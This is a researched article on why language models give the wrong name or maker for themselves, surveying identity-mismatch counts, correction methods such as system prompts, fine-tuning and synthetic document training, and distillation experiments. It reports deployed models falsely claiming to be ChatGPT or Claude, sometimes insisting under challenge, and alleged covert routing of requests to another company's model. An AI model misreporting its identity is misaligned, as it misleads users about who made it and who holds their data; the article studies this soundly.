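# Can a language model's false beliefs about its own identity be durably corrected?

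## What it means for a model to be wrong about itself, and to be corrected

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies release these models as named chat assistants. OpenAI has ChatGPT, Anthropic has Claude, Google has Gemini, and the Chinese company DeepSeek names its models after itself. The models sometimes give the wrong name when asked. A survey on the forum LessWrong, *who do llms self identify as*, put short questions of this kind to 190 models. One DeepSeek model, when asked its name in Russian, answered "My name is ChatGPT!"

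The answer is an identity mismatch because the model claimed a name or maker other than its official one. It is also evidence of a false self-belief. A model's self-belief is what it says and acts on about its own name, maker, version, lineage or nature; the term doesn't imply consciousness. One wrong answer is weak evidence, because a model picks its words partly at random and may give the right name on the next try. But some models repeatedly give the same wrong name, and their developers would like to correct this permanently.

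### Why a model has no direct view of its own name

In the first and longest phase of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model can continue a news story about ChatGPT or a forum thread about Claude, but nothing in its training text identifies which assistant it is. The developer can supply that fact either through the further training that turns a base model into an instruct model, which answers as an assistant, or through the system prompt, which is text that the developer or operator places before a conversation. A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds).

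According to the *custom identity* guide for nanochat, a small open-source chat model, a model trained only on general internet text knows nothing about itself. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, attribute wrong names to this gap. Without explicit guidance, a model falls back on patterns from its early training text, which mentions many other models. After ChatGPT came out, the LessWrong author writes, virtually any model trained to be an assistant named OpenAI as its maker. That was a sensible guess, because for some years the assistant described in the training text was mostly ChatGPT.

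In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) tracked the change across the published training stages of a version of OLMo 2, an open model, with about a billion weights. Šekrst counted how often the model wrote as an AI in the first person and how often it described an AI from outside. For every 100 continuations with an outside description, the base model produced between six and seven in the first person, and the finished assistant produced 195. So the base model readily wrote about chatbots but seldom wrote as one. Šekrst's questions concerned being an AI and being conscious, and the models were small. Names probably work the same way, but that is an inference.

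Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, with no system prompt. The models identified with the right family but did not know their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, in Claude's case) or their version. Variengien then gave models free access to the web and to coding tools so that they could test their own abilities, but they barely revised their beliefs about themselves. Most of the revisions occurred when a model worked out when its training data ended and assumed that it must be a model released after that date.

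The experiments reviewed in *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) don't show that a model could instead learn its identity by looking inward. They cover a year of work on whether models can detect concepts that researchers inject into their internal states. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors account for much of the apparent success. Even if a model did notice an injected concept, it would not learn from this what its maker calls it.

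### Which facts a model can get wrong

Name, maker, version, lineage and being an AI are separate facts, and a model can be right about one and wrong about another. GPT-4 has answered through OpenAI's API that it was GPT-3, which gets the maker right and the version wrong. Outsiders often cannot check a model's lineage, meaning what it descends from. A developer noticed that Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, used parts of Meta's LLaMA architecture under new names and without credit. Li and colleagues list this as identity confusion, although the evidence came from the model's files, not its answers. Šekrst's finished OLMo assistant usually answered "Are you conscious?" with a denial that began "As an AI language model". But when asked to write a diary entry as itself, the same model described a human's day in 24 of 25 attempts.

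Li and colleagues sort such errors into six types:

- Self-identification confusion: the model gives another model's name or version.
- Creation confusion: it names the wrong creator.
- Relationship confusion: it claims a tie to a company that had no part in it. Google's Bard answered in Chinese that Baidu had developed it.
- Profile confusion: it gives a vague or wrong account of its purpose, version or background.
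- Reference confusion: it sends the user to another company's links. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, once gave out a link to OpenAI's developer pages.
- Capabilities confusion: it claims skills it does not have, such as medical diagnosis.

Only four of the six categories appeared in tests of 27 models, and creation confusion made up 63% of the cases. The categories overlap, since Bard's answer would fit under creation as well as relationship. Still, the list shows that a model can give its own name correctly and continue to direct users to the wrong company.

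### The first-person link

The third-person fact "Anthropic makes Claude" is true whoever states it, but the first-person link "I am Claude" is true when Claude produces it and false when Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, does.

The philosopher John Perry gave the classic treatment of this difference in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess." No description can replace the "I" in that belief unless he also believes that the description fits him.

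Perry's later essay *On Knowing Who I Am* (2023) describes a case closer to that of a language model, though Perry does not draw the comparison. A soldier with amnesia reads a list of everyone who fought in a battle, with a few facts about each, and cannot tell which of them he is. A base model is in much the same position with its text about assistants. The soldier still knows whose mouth to put the food in when he feels hungry, and some models may have a faint counterpart to this kind of self-knowledge. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in the model's own turn, the user's turn and the system message. In 13 of 25 models, the internal states set the model's own message apart from the other two. The experiments did not involve names, so at most they suggest that a model can mark text as its own without linking it to a name.

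Suppose a company called Harbor Lab releases a model named Tessel, which says it is ChatGPT when asked. Tessel's facts about ChatGPT are all correct, including that OpenAI makes it and that OpenAI's privacy policy covers chats with it. The mistake is the link from "I" to ChatGPT, and it carries over to every answer that depends on the link, including who made the model, where to report a bug and which company holds the user's data. If Harbor Lab links "I" to Tessel instead, all of these answers should change together. Researchers use the term "ripple effect" for changes in answers that follow logically from an altered fact.

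Harbor Lab has to teach the model facts about Tessel along with the new link, because the web had a great many pages about ChatGPT before Tessel existed and none about Tessel. Training can also produce a correct answer without correcting the model's false belief about itself. If Harbor Lab taught the model that Harbor Lab makes ChatGPT, Tessel would name the right maker when a user asked, but it would still take itself for ChatGPT and would now have a false belief about ChatGPT as well.

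### False beliefs and assigned roles

An unofficial name is not always an error. A bank that builds its help desk on Tessel may write in the system prompt that the assistant's name is Penny, and "I'm Penny" is then the answer the bank wants. Something similar happens in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, which lets programmers choose among several companies' models. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, one user reported that the model had guessed its version wrong and given another Claude model's name. Another user asked the same question in their own set-up and got "I'm Antigravity," which names the product but not the model.

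Researchers who count mismatches have to keep the two apart. The LessWrong author used no system prompt and dropped any hosting service that added hidden text before the question. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026), an automated test of how models identify themselves, sorts the answers instead. An unqualified "I'm Y" from a model that is X counts as a direct false claim. A wrong name given in role play or as a guess ("If I were to guess…") goes into a separate category, and an answer that avoids the question goes into another.

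Šekrst doubts that role and belief differ fundamentally in a language model. An actor playing Hamlet will say on stage that she is Danish and deny it offstage, whereas a language model produces every answer by the same process of prediction. That seems right, but a cruder distinction is enough for the purpose of correction. A role goes away when the operator removes the prompt that assigned it, while a false self-belief appears even when no prompt has assigned it.

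Another objection is that the "wrong" name may be partly right. The LessWrong author argues that a persona able to run on many models has a better claim to still be itself on new weights than a persona tied to one set. A model that concludes "I am Claude" from heavy training on Claude-like text would fall somewhere in between. The argument is somewhat persuasive about character, since a model could take on Claude's manner and values along with the name. It is much less so about who made the model. However much Tessel resembles ChatGPT, OpenAI did not release it and is not responsible for what happens to its users' data.

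### Three ways to correct Tessel

Harbor Lab's easiest option is to add a system prompt, "You are Tessel, made by Harbor Lab", before the user's first message in every conversation. The change takes effect immediately, and Harbor Lab can include as many facts as it likes. The weights don't change, so whatever made the model answer "ChatGPT" is still there.

Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The nanochat guide's recipe is to write a file of facts about the model, have another language model turn the file into practice conversations, and mix these into the training data. Synthetic document finetuning is a variant that uses large numbers of machine-written articles, reports and other documents that treat the chosen claim as true. For example, Harbor Lab might generate thousands of pages that mention in passing that Tessel is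 its assistant. Such documents teach third-person facts, and experiments are needed to find out whether the model also applies those facts to itself.

The narrowest option is direct weight editing. An engineer identifies weights that seem to hold a particular fact, computes a change that should replace it with another, and applies the change without a full round of training. Researchers developed these methods largely on facts about the world, such as which city a landmark is in. The subject of a self-belief like "I am ChatGPT" is "I" or "you" rather than a name, and those words appear in almost every conversation, so success with landmarks is only indirect evidence that editing would work on self-beliefs.

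### What a durable correction has to withstand

The easy part is getting the model to answer "Tessel" to the question Harbor Lab trained it on. A lasting correction should pass all of the following tests.

| Test | What the tester asks or does | What a corrected Tessel answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | "What is your name?" | Tessel |
| Paraphrase | "Which assistant am I talking to?" | Tessel |
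| Another language | The same questions in Chinese or Japanese | Tessel |
| Indirect question | "Whose privacy policy applies to this chat?", in Harbor Lab's own app | Harbor Lab's |
| Challenge | "You write exactly like ChatGPT. Admit that's what you are." | Still Tessel |
| Removal of the prompt | All of the above with no system prompt | The same answers |
| Later training | All of the above after Harbor Lab trains the model further, say on coding | The same answers |

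Indirect questions matter because a developer can train a model to recite the right introduction. When Li and colleagues ran the Spartacus tests, iFlytek had already addressed Spark's identity problem, and Spark answered every identity question with the same stock greeting, which gave its name and maker. The questions included machine-generated rewordings, so Spark did pass the test of paraphrase, but the result doesn't show whether it would have named iFlytek when a question only presupposed the answer. Researchers use the term "belief depth" for how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge when the model uses it, when it is challenged, and in the model's internal states.

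False self-beliefs can also persist when challenged. When a user asked Bard in Chinese whether Google had developed it, Bard said no, and it kept naming Baidu as its developer even after the user switched to English. Sticking to an answer under challenge therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is right.

A model that gets its name from a system prompt can still pass the removal test if its weights already hold that name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes a case where they apparently did not. In its web interface, GPT-4o corrected questioners who took it for another company's model. Through the programming interface, what was supposedly the same model became badly confused, most of all when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was. The system prompt is the most likely reason, although the two services may have differed in other ways. How much this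 matters depends on who controls the prompt. Harbor Lab can keep one in place in its own app, but if it publishes Tessel's weights, anyone can run the model without it.

The correction must leave Tessel's knowledge of ChatGPT unchanged, a requirement known as specificity. Tessel should still say that OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and when asked to compare itself with ChatGPT, it should treat them as two different assistants.

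## Surveys of deployed models that give the wrong name

Developers usually try to teach an assistant its name before they release it. If a released model still gives the wrong name when no system prompt supplies the right one, this training failed to remove the error. The surveys below measured models' beliefs about themselves directly, so we don't have to extrapolate from research on their beliefs about the world. But companies rarely publish how they trained a model to give its name, so the surveys are better evidence of how much error remains than of which method works.

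### Three counts

Li and colleagues made the first systematic count in 2024. They asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions and stopped at the first answer that showed any kind of confusion about its identity. Seven models (25.93%) gave such an answer. Because of this stopping rule, a model that gave the wrong name once counted the same as one that always did. The sample was also odd because three of the 27 models were versions of GPT-2, a base model from 2019.

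In March 2026, a sweep of 102 models used 32 prompts in English and Chinese, some as short as "hi", and collected 56 answers per model. The number of models that claimed to be a different one is 36 in the write-up's summary but 38 in its results. The second figure is probably right, because the results also count 64 models that always gave their official name, which brings the total to 102. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale claimed another identity 77% of the time, Kimi K2.5 39% and DeepSeek V3 16%. DeepSeek V3 wrote "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly" in its reasoning before answering. These rates are approximate because the sweep's software searched for the names of models and companies, so it could count a passing mention as a claim.

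The LessWrong survey of 190 models, from the summer of 2026, is by far the largest. It collected five answers to each of eight short questions in each of eight languages (English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, French, Spanish and Vietnamese), or 320 answers per model. A small OpenAI model then extracted the name or maker claimed in each answer. About 60% of the models gave a mismatched name at least once. Mismatched names appeared in about 8% of all answers, but in less than 1% of the median model's answers.

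The 60% figure depends heavily on the number of questions. If a model gives a wrong name with probability *p* on each answer, the chance of at least one wrong name in *n* independent answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error rate of 0.3% and 320 answers, the chance is 1 − 0.997^320, or about 62%. So a model that gets its name right 997 times in 1,000 is more likely than not to count as mismatched. Independence is a reasonable assumption because each answer came from a separate request. If the errors are concentrated in a few questions and the average rate stays the same, the chance is slightly higher.

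The same formula shows why the three headline figures are not comparable:

| Survey | Models | Answers per model | Models with at least one mismatch | Chance of catching a model with a 0.3% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | up to 77 | 26% | up to 21% |
| March 2026 | 102 | 56 | 37% | 15% |
| Summer 2026 | 190 | 320 | about 60% | 62% |

The rise from 26% to 60% is therefore not evidence that models have become worse at naming themselves. The gap between the average and median error rates is more informative. If half of the models are wrong in under 1% of their answers and the overall average is 8%, the other half must average roughly 15% or more. Whatever developers do before release seems to work almost completely for half of the models and much less well for the rest.

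### Corrections that hold in one language and fail in another

Across all models in the summer survey, English questions produced the fewest mismatches and Japanese questions the most. Claude Opus 4.8, however, gave a wrong name only in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models never gave a wrong name in Chinese but often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish.

Each company may have taught its model its name mostly in the company's main language, with the training carrying over only partly to other languages. This explanation fits Qwen2.5 well but Opus 4.8 less well, since Opus 4.8 made no mistakes in Japanese or Korean, and Anthropic presumably did not concentrate on those languages either. The LessWrong post points out that Chinese text from a language model is much more likely to come from DeepSeek, so a question in Chinese may make that name a better guess. Perhaps a correction fails where examples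 of the right name are scarce and a rival name is common.

In the March sweep, however, several Qwen models gave wrong names in Chinese but not in English, the opposite of what one would expect if Alibaba's training were strongest in Chinese. These may have been different versions from those in the summer survey. Both sweeps were done without access to training data, so all of these explanations are guesses. Whatever the cause, Harbor Lab would probably see Tessel's best result if it tested only in English.

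### One wrong name or many

Some models nearly always give the same wrong name when they misidentify themselves. About 95–100% of the mismatches from Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 were claims to be Claude, and the instruct versions of OLMo were similarly consistent in claiming to be ChatGPT. By contrast, Perceptron Mk1 gave a mismatched name in 88% of its answers, but it claimed more than a dozen different identities, and the most common one made up fewer than half of the mismatches.

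Kimi K2 seems to hold a definite false belief about its identity, for which distillation is a common explanation, and its developer has to displace that belief. Perceptron Mk1 seems to have no settled belief about its identity, so its developer may only have to supply one. A single count of mismatches combines these two kinds of model, although they probably need different corrections. No survey trained models of both kinds to find out which is harder to correct.

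The summer survey also tested whether models would accept a name suggested by the user. It used the question "Are you X?" in English and Chinese, where X was one of ten real assistants, leaving out the model's own family, or one of three invented ones called Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. A model that accepts an invented name is just agreeing with the user, so these names give a baseline for that tendency. Models accepted Qwen most often, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none accepted Mistral or Llama.

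This ranking differs from the one for open questions, where the most common wrong names were ChatGPT and Claude. A model may never give the name Qwen unprompted and still answer yes when asked if it is Qwen, so a tester who asks only "Who are you?" will miss some errors. The leading question is a mild challenge because it lasts one turn and nobody disputes the model's answer if it is no.

### Hidden prompts

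Leaving the system prompt blank doesn't guarantee that a model's answer comes from its weights alone. Both 2026 sweeps reached most of their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different hosts, and some hosts add text before the user's message. If that text includes "You are a helpful assistant named…", the model can repeat that name.

The summer survey screened for hidden text added by hosts by sending a message such as "hi" and checking the host's count of tokens (short pieces of text). More than ten meant the host had probably added something. Of 238 models on OpenRouter, 180 had at least one host that passed, and ten more open models, run separately, brought the total to 190. In March, 25 models had dropped out because every available host added hidden text, including Grok 4 and 4.1, several MiniMax models and ByteDance's Seed.

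A system prompt can hide a model's tendency to misidentify itself, as it did with Kimi K2.5. In March, without a prompt stating its identity, the model claimed another identity 39% of the time. In Kimi's *Which Model Are You?*, a conversation from Moonshot's app, a user asked the model how it knew which model it was. Its reasoning cited a system prompt that began "You are Kimi K2.5, an AI assistant developed by Moonshot AI", and it answered that system instructions supplied its identity. The app's users would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

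Counting tokens can miss a host that compresses the weights, filters the answers or sends the request to a different model. The LessWrong post compared several hosts that had passed the screen. Claude Opus 4.8 had about the same mismatch rate through Anthropic's own service and Amazon's, but a significantly higher one through Google's. The cause is unclear. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate through Google was lower, but the difference could be due to chance.

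### Wrong names under conversational pressure

The sweeps mostly recorded a model's first answer to a short question. In STEMMA, Krishna and Jain made the question harder to recognize by writing 12 prompts that ask indirectly about the model, its maker or its maker's country, for instance inside a story or an image. If the model avoided the question, a second AI system asked up to three more, each more direct than the last. They ran 120 of these conversations with each of the 16 models, or 90 if the model could not read images.

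The strict rate is the share of conversations in which the model made a direct false claim about itself. The lenient rate also counts guesses and claims made in role play. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rates, at 82% strict and 96% lenient. Qwen3.5-Plus had 74% and 92%, and Step-3.5-Flash had 66% and 81%. The lowest strict rate was 0%, and GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B were all close to zero.

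Kimi K2.5 had a strict rate of 61%, well above its 39% in March, and Step-3.5-Flash had been at 27%. The comparison is rough because the questions and scoring differ, but it suggests that indirect questions and follow-ups bring out errors that a plain question misses. Some of the high lenient rates come from prompts that practically ask the model to guess. The line between strict and lenient is also unreliable because an AI judge gave every verdict, and when Krishna and Jain checked a subset by hand, they found that it was inconsistent about which false claims were direct.

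A low score doesn't always mean that a model identifies itself correctly, because a conversation in which it never identifies itself also counts in its favor. Hidden prompts may also have lowered some scores. Krishna and Jain used OpenRouter, where the March sweep had found no host for Grok 4.1 that left the prompt unchanged. If their requests went through the same hosts, hidden text may partly explain Grok's near-zero rate. MiniMax-M2.5 was on the same list and still had the worst score, so a hidden prompt doesn't guarantee a right answer.

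The most encouraging result is the improvement between versions. The strict rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. MiniMax's newer version also improved, but by less. Krishna and Jain suggest that the companies strengthened their identity training, but say this needs checking. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and nobody outside the companies knows which change caused the improvement.

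Spark is a similar case. Li and colleagues could compare its clean result only with earlier reports from users. They did not have the old version's score on the same questions or know what iFlytek had changed, and an experiment on correction needs both pieces of information.

### GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3

Two cases from 2026 show how hard it is to tell from outside what a model believes and why it changed. In the first, a user reported that GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, was sure it was Claude and refused to believe otherwise when the user corrected it. It did agree to check which model was named in the configuration of the coding agent it was running in.

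The coding agent's instructions may explain why the model appeared to hold a false belief about itself even when challenged. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (Berczi and Kim, 2026) asked GLM 5.2 who it was with an empty system prompt, and the model named itself correctly in all ten runs. (On indirect questions, it named OpenAI as its creator in 2 of 14.) Coding agents put their own instructions before the conversation, and some companies write theirs for Claude. If this one did, the user was disputing a role the model had been assigned, and the model had some reason to trust its instructions over an unsupported remark. The report doesn't establish whether this happened.

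The evidence on Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is better. On 17 July, Berczi and Kim asked it directly who it was, again with an empty system prompt. It answered Kimi six times and Claude four times. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt got 7 Claude answers in 48, about 15%, and none from the Qwen and GPT models he used for comparison. Most of the seven came from a single wording of the question. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* quotes a user who put the rate at one in ten. These estimates are compatible, because the wording clearly matters and Berczi and Kim had only ten answers, so the true rate in their test could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

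Three days later, on 20 July, Berczi and Kim repeated the direct question, and K3 called itself Kimi all ten times. It never claimed to be Claude in 40 answers across four of their test conditions. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) also reported that Kimi had stopped claiming to be Claude, but its only evidence is the same retest.

If K3 still claimed to be Claude 40% of the time, the probability of ten answers in a row without that claim would be about 0.6%. At Greenblatt's rate of 15%, it would be about 20%, so the direct question alone is weak evidence of a change. The probability of forty such answers at 15% would be only about 0.15%. Something had probably changed, unless the four conditions were much less likely to produce the error in the first place.

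Berczi and Kim infer that Moonshot made a fix on its servers, which could mean a new system prompt, a filter on the answers or newly trained weights. Moonshot certainly had software between the user and the model, since 40 of 48 requests on politically sensitive topics returned an immediate error before K3 could answer. A system prompt would be the quickest fix, and three days is a short time to retrain and test a model of this size, so a prompt or filter seems more likely than new weights. But this is a guess about how companies work, and we can't tell from the answers which explanation is right.

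Kimi K2.6 made direct false claims in only 11% of STEMMA's conversations, even under pressure, but its successor called itself Claude in reply to a plain question. Although the tests are too different to compare directly, Moonshot's improvement in K2.6 evidently did not prevent the problem in the next model.

### When "Claude" may be the right answer

All of these counts assume that the model a user asks for is the model that answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) alleged that Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and displayed the replies as Kimi's. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Claude's Opus models, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If one of those customers had asked the model its name and it had answered "Claude", the answer would have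 been true.

Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of relaying requests, but more selectively. DeepSeek allegedly checked requests for text showing that the user was working in a coding tool such as Claude Code, and forwarded some of those that had it to Opus. The short questions in the sweeps contained no such text, so relaying would explain few of DeepSeek's mismatches. It also would not explain why DeepSeek models so often said they were ChatGPT.

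Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and its evidence comes from internal records that outsiders can't inspect. Some officials in China apparently take the allegation seriously. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) relays a report that the country's internet regulator was investigating the two companies, apparently over concern that they had exposed users' data. An investigation doesn't confirm the allegation.

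Some evidence suggests that routing is not the whole explanation for Kimi K3. When Greenblatt wrote the beginning of K3's answer and let the model continue, it produced the dated version labels that Anthropic uses for its models, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". According to Berczi and Kim, real Claude models never give these labels for themselves, so at least those answers probably came from K3. K3's style also differed from Claude's. In one set of test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" 88% of the time, compared with 11% for K3. This is weaker evidence, because Anthropic says that most of the relayed requests went to Opus, which may write differently from Sonnet.

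Routing could also explain the change in July. If some of the answers that named Claude came from Claude, they would have stopped when Moonshot stopped forwarding those requests, without any correction to Moonshot's own model.

A test on K3's weights could separate these explanations. Moonshot published the weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes, on 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone with the hardware to run them can now ask K3 its name without going through Moonshot's servers. Greenblatt ran his tests before the release, as did Berczi and Kim. If the published model still calls itself Claude, the fix on the servers was probably a prompt or a filter. If it doesn't, Moonshot may have changed the weights before publishing them, or it may have been relaying requests in July.

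The tester would also have to check the model's chat template, the code that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. Open models come with one, and it can insert a system prompt without the user's knowledge. In *fix-default-system-prompt* (bigmoyan), a Moonshot staff member repaired a template that had failed to add the company's default prompt at the start of a conversation. Anyone testing what the weights hold has to remove that prompt.

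## Training experiments on how a false identity gets in

Outsiders can't see a company's training data, but they can train an open model on text they choose and check whether the name it gives itself changes. In July 2026, researchers trained open models on another model's answers to everyday questions, after removing anything that mentioned an AI model or company. The trained models often gave the other model's name as their own. This measured their self-beliefs directly, as far as answers to identity questions reveal them.

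### A thousand answers without a name

The researchers took 1,000 requests from No Robots, a public collection in which people wrote both the requests and the answers. They collected new answers from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. An automatic filter removed the roughly 1.2% of examples that touched on AI or a model's identity. In distillation, the model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student.

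The researchers then used a light form of fine-tuning to train each student on one teacher's answers. As a control, they also fine-tuned a copy of each student on the original human answers, because any fine-tuning might change how a model talks about itself. After training, they asked every student 22 identity questions, eight times each, with no system prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini judged which name the student claimed.

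These are the results for OLMo-3-32B, a base model with public training data:

| Name claimed | Before fine-tuning | After human answers | After the teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 25.6% | 45.5% | 70.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 52.8% (Claude Sonnet 4) |

Training on the human answers raised the GPT rate by 20 points, although those answers had nothing to do with GPT. Part of the reason is that the model named some AI more often, in 62.5% of its answers instead of 50%. But GPT's share of those names also rose, from 51% to 73%. Perhaps the human answers taught the base model to reply as an assistant, and its default guess was that it was ChatGPT. Whatever the reason, GPT-4o's answers account for only about 25 points of the rise in the GPT rate. The 50-point rise for Claude seems to come entirely from the teacher.

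The change also appeared when the question was worded casually, as "who do you work for lol". The model named OpenAI in seven of eight replies after training on GPT-4o's answers, and Anthropic in seven of eight after training on Sonnet 4's.

The researchers trained each student only once per teacher, with a single random seed, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. Each student also gave only 176 answers, and eight answers to the same question provide less information than answers to eight different questions. The gaps in the table are too large for these limitations to matter much, but smaller differences mean little. For example, the student trained on Sonnet 5's answers had a Claude rate of 54.0%, a difference of only two answers from the student trained on Sonnet 4's, which had the lower rate.

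The result resembles subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait, such as a favorite animal, from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. But according to Nature Asia's summary of the original study, subliminal learning occurs mainly when the teacher and student are the same model. OLMo-3 is neither GPT nor Claude, so it must have picked up the name in another way.

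### Why the style might bring the name

The researchers attribute this to the student having already learned which name goes with which style during pretraining, the first phase of training. Pretraining text now includes a great deal of chatbot writing, often with the chatbot's name attached. For example, one document in an earlier OLMo collection is a conversation in which a user asks Claude why anyone should take an interest in Claude. A model trained to predict such text learns what Claude's answers look like and that their writer calls itself Claude. Fine-tuning on Claude's answers makes the model write that way, and "Claude" is then the most likely continuation when someone asks its name.

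If this is right, the effect should depend on how often a name appears in the pretraining text. OLMo-3's corpus mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times, a ratio of about 950 to 1. Training on DeepSeek-V3's answers had little effect on what OLMo-3-32B called itself. Across nine base models, the effect was also larger in those with more recent training data. After training on GPT-4o's answers, all of them claimed to be GPT more often except Pythia, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT. Claude's name transferred only to later models, and Gemini's only to Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which are among the newest.

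Students also tended to name an older, better-known model from their teacher's family. For example, a Qwen model trained on Sonnet 4's answers identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests that the name came from old web pages rather than from the teacher's answers.

Newer models fit this pattern less well. GPT-5.5's answers transferred little, and the researchers suggest that its style has moved away from the ChatGPT style common in the pretraining text. Sonnet 5 generally transferred less than Sonnet 4, and they offer the same explanation, but the two were equally effective on OLMo-3-32B. Mentions are also a crude measure of how much of a model's writing the student has seen, and some of the hits for "Claude" probably refer to painters with that name.

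To test the role of style directly, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers as a caveman might speak, with no formatting. A list of places became "Brazil have Rio de Janeiro. Brazil have many cities." They trained the three instruct models that had responded most strongly to the original answers on the rewrites. In two of them, nearly all the effect disappeared. DeepSeek-V3.1 kept 28 of its 66 points, so it seems to have responded to the content of the answers as well.

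### The writer or the style

A follow-up from August 2026, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, complicates this. The experimenters had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash imitate one another, either by name or from three unlabeled examples, and trained three student models on the resulting text.

Training on ordinary answers largely reproduced the July result. Claims to belong to the teacher's family rose by an average of 17.1 points over the human control, and the pattern across the nine teacher-student pairs correlated with July's at 0.825. With imitated answers, the names the students gave themselves still followed the model that wrote the answers. Claims to be the imitated model rose by only 0.3 points, even though the students' own writing moved 10.6 points toward that model, according to a classifier trained to tell the three teachers apart.

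The imitation was only partial, which weakens this evidence against the style explanation. The classifier attributed the students' writing mainly to the real writer in 35 of 36 cases. If claims to a model's name rise in proportion to similarity in style, moving about a tenth of the way to another model's style should raise claims to its name by about a tenth of 17 points, or just under two, which is within the margin of error.

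The result from the most successful imitation is harder to dismiss. When Gemini imitated GPT, the students' writing moved 30.5 points toward GPT across three seeds, but their claims to be GPT fell by 2.5 points, which could be chance. GPT was still an awkward target because one student, a Qwen base model, had claimed to be GPT less often after training on GPT's ordinary answers, for reasons the experimenters can't explain.

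The caveman test can't separate the effect of Claude's style from the effect of Claude being the writer, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the caveman versions and so removed both. Both sets of results could be explained if the real writer leaves a trace that survives imitation and that the classifiers don't detect. The follow-up suggests such a trace but did not find one. DeepSeek-V3.1 is again a partial exception, because some of the student's claims shifted from Gemini to Claude when Gemini imitated Claude.

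So Harbor Lab could not keep the name "ChatGPT" out of Tessel just by deleting it from ChatGPT's answers. Asking ChatGPT to write in a house style might not be enough either.

### What identity training leaves in place

The July researchers repeated the experiment on ten instruct models, whose developers had presumably taught them their own names, and the results varied widely. Nvidia's Nemotron models barely changed. The only change in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, was that it claimed to be GPT more often. A model called Inkling changed only when trained on Gemini's answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B changed the most. Qwen called itself Claude in 0.6% of answers as released, in 4.0% after training on human answers, and in 40.3% after one pass of training on Sonnet 4's answers.

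The training examples didn't contain the name "Claude", so Qwen can't have learned from them which name belongs to that style. It must have learned the connection earlier, and the training that made it answer "Qwen" left that connection in its weights. Identity training probably also suppresses the association in other models without removing it. Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B both changed much more as base models than as instruct models, as one would expect if this is right.

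This remains an inference because instruct training changes a lot besides a model's name, and nobody compared a model before and after identity training alone. Nemotron's resistance could mean that its training erased the link or that the link was never strong.

The follow-up found that a model can identify less with its own name even when no other name replaces it. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.1 identified strongly as themselves before fine-tuning, but much less after 16 small updates on human-written answers to ordinary requests. AI-written answers weakened this identification less, perhaps because they at least kept the models writing like assistants.

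Alibaba may have begun teaching its models their identity before instruct training. Two Qwen 3.5 base models frequently called themselves Qwen before any fine-tuning, which suggests that their pretraining text included material about their identity. Any such material evidently did not stop the larger Qwen instruct model from calling itself Claude in two answers out of five, though nobody tested how that model would have behaved without it.

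### A new name with the old politics

The researchers also checked whether the Qwen model that had begun to call itself Claude would answer sensitive questions about China as Claude does. They wrote 20 such questions and collected five answers to each. The teachers, Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, almost never asserted the Chinese government's position, while all of the fine-tuned Qwen models did significantly more often. For example, the Claude-trained model called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five answers, while Sonnet 4 called Taiwan's status "complex and contested".

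This model claimed to be Claude only 40% of the time, so it may have answered many of the political questions as Qwen, which weakens the test. Berczi and Kim avoided that problem by telling an older model, Qwen3-235B, in the system prompt that it was Claude, and it still gave no uncensored answers. GLM 5.2, however, answered such questions much more freely when told it was Claude, so giving a model another name can change its other behavior but doesn't always do so.

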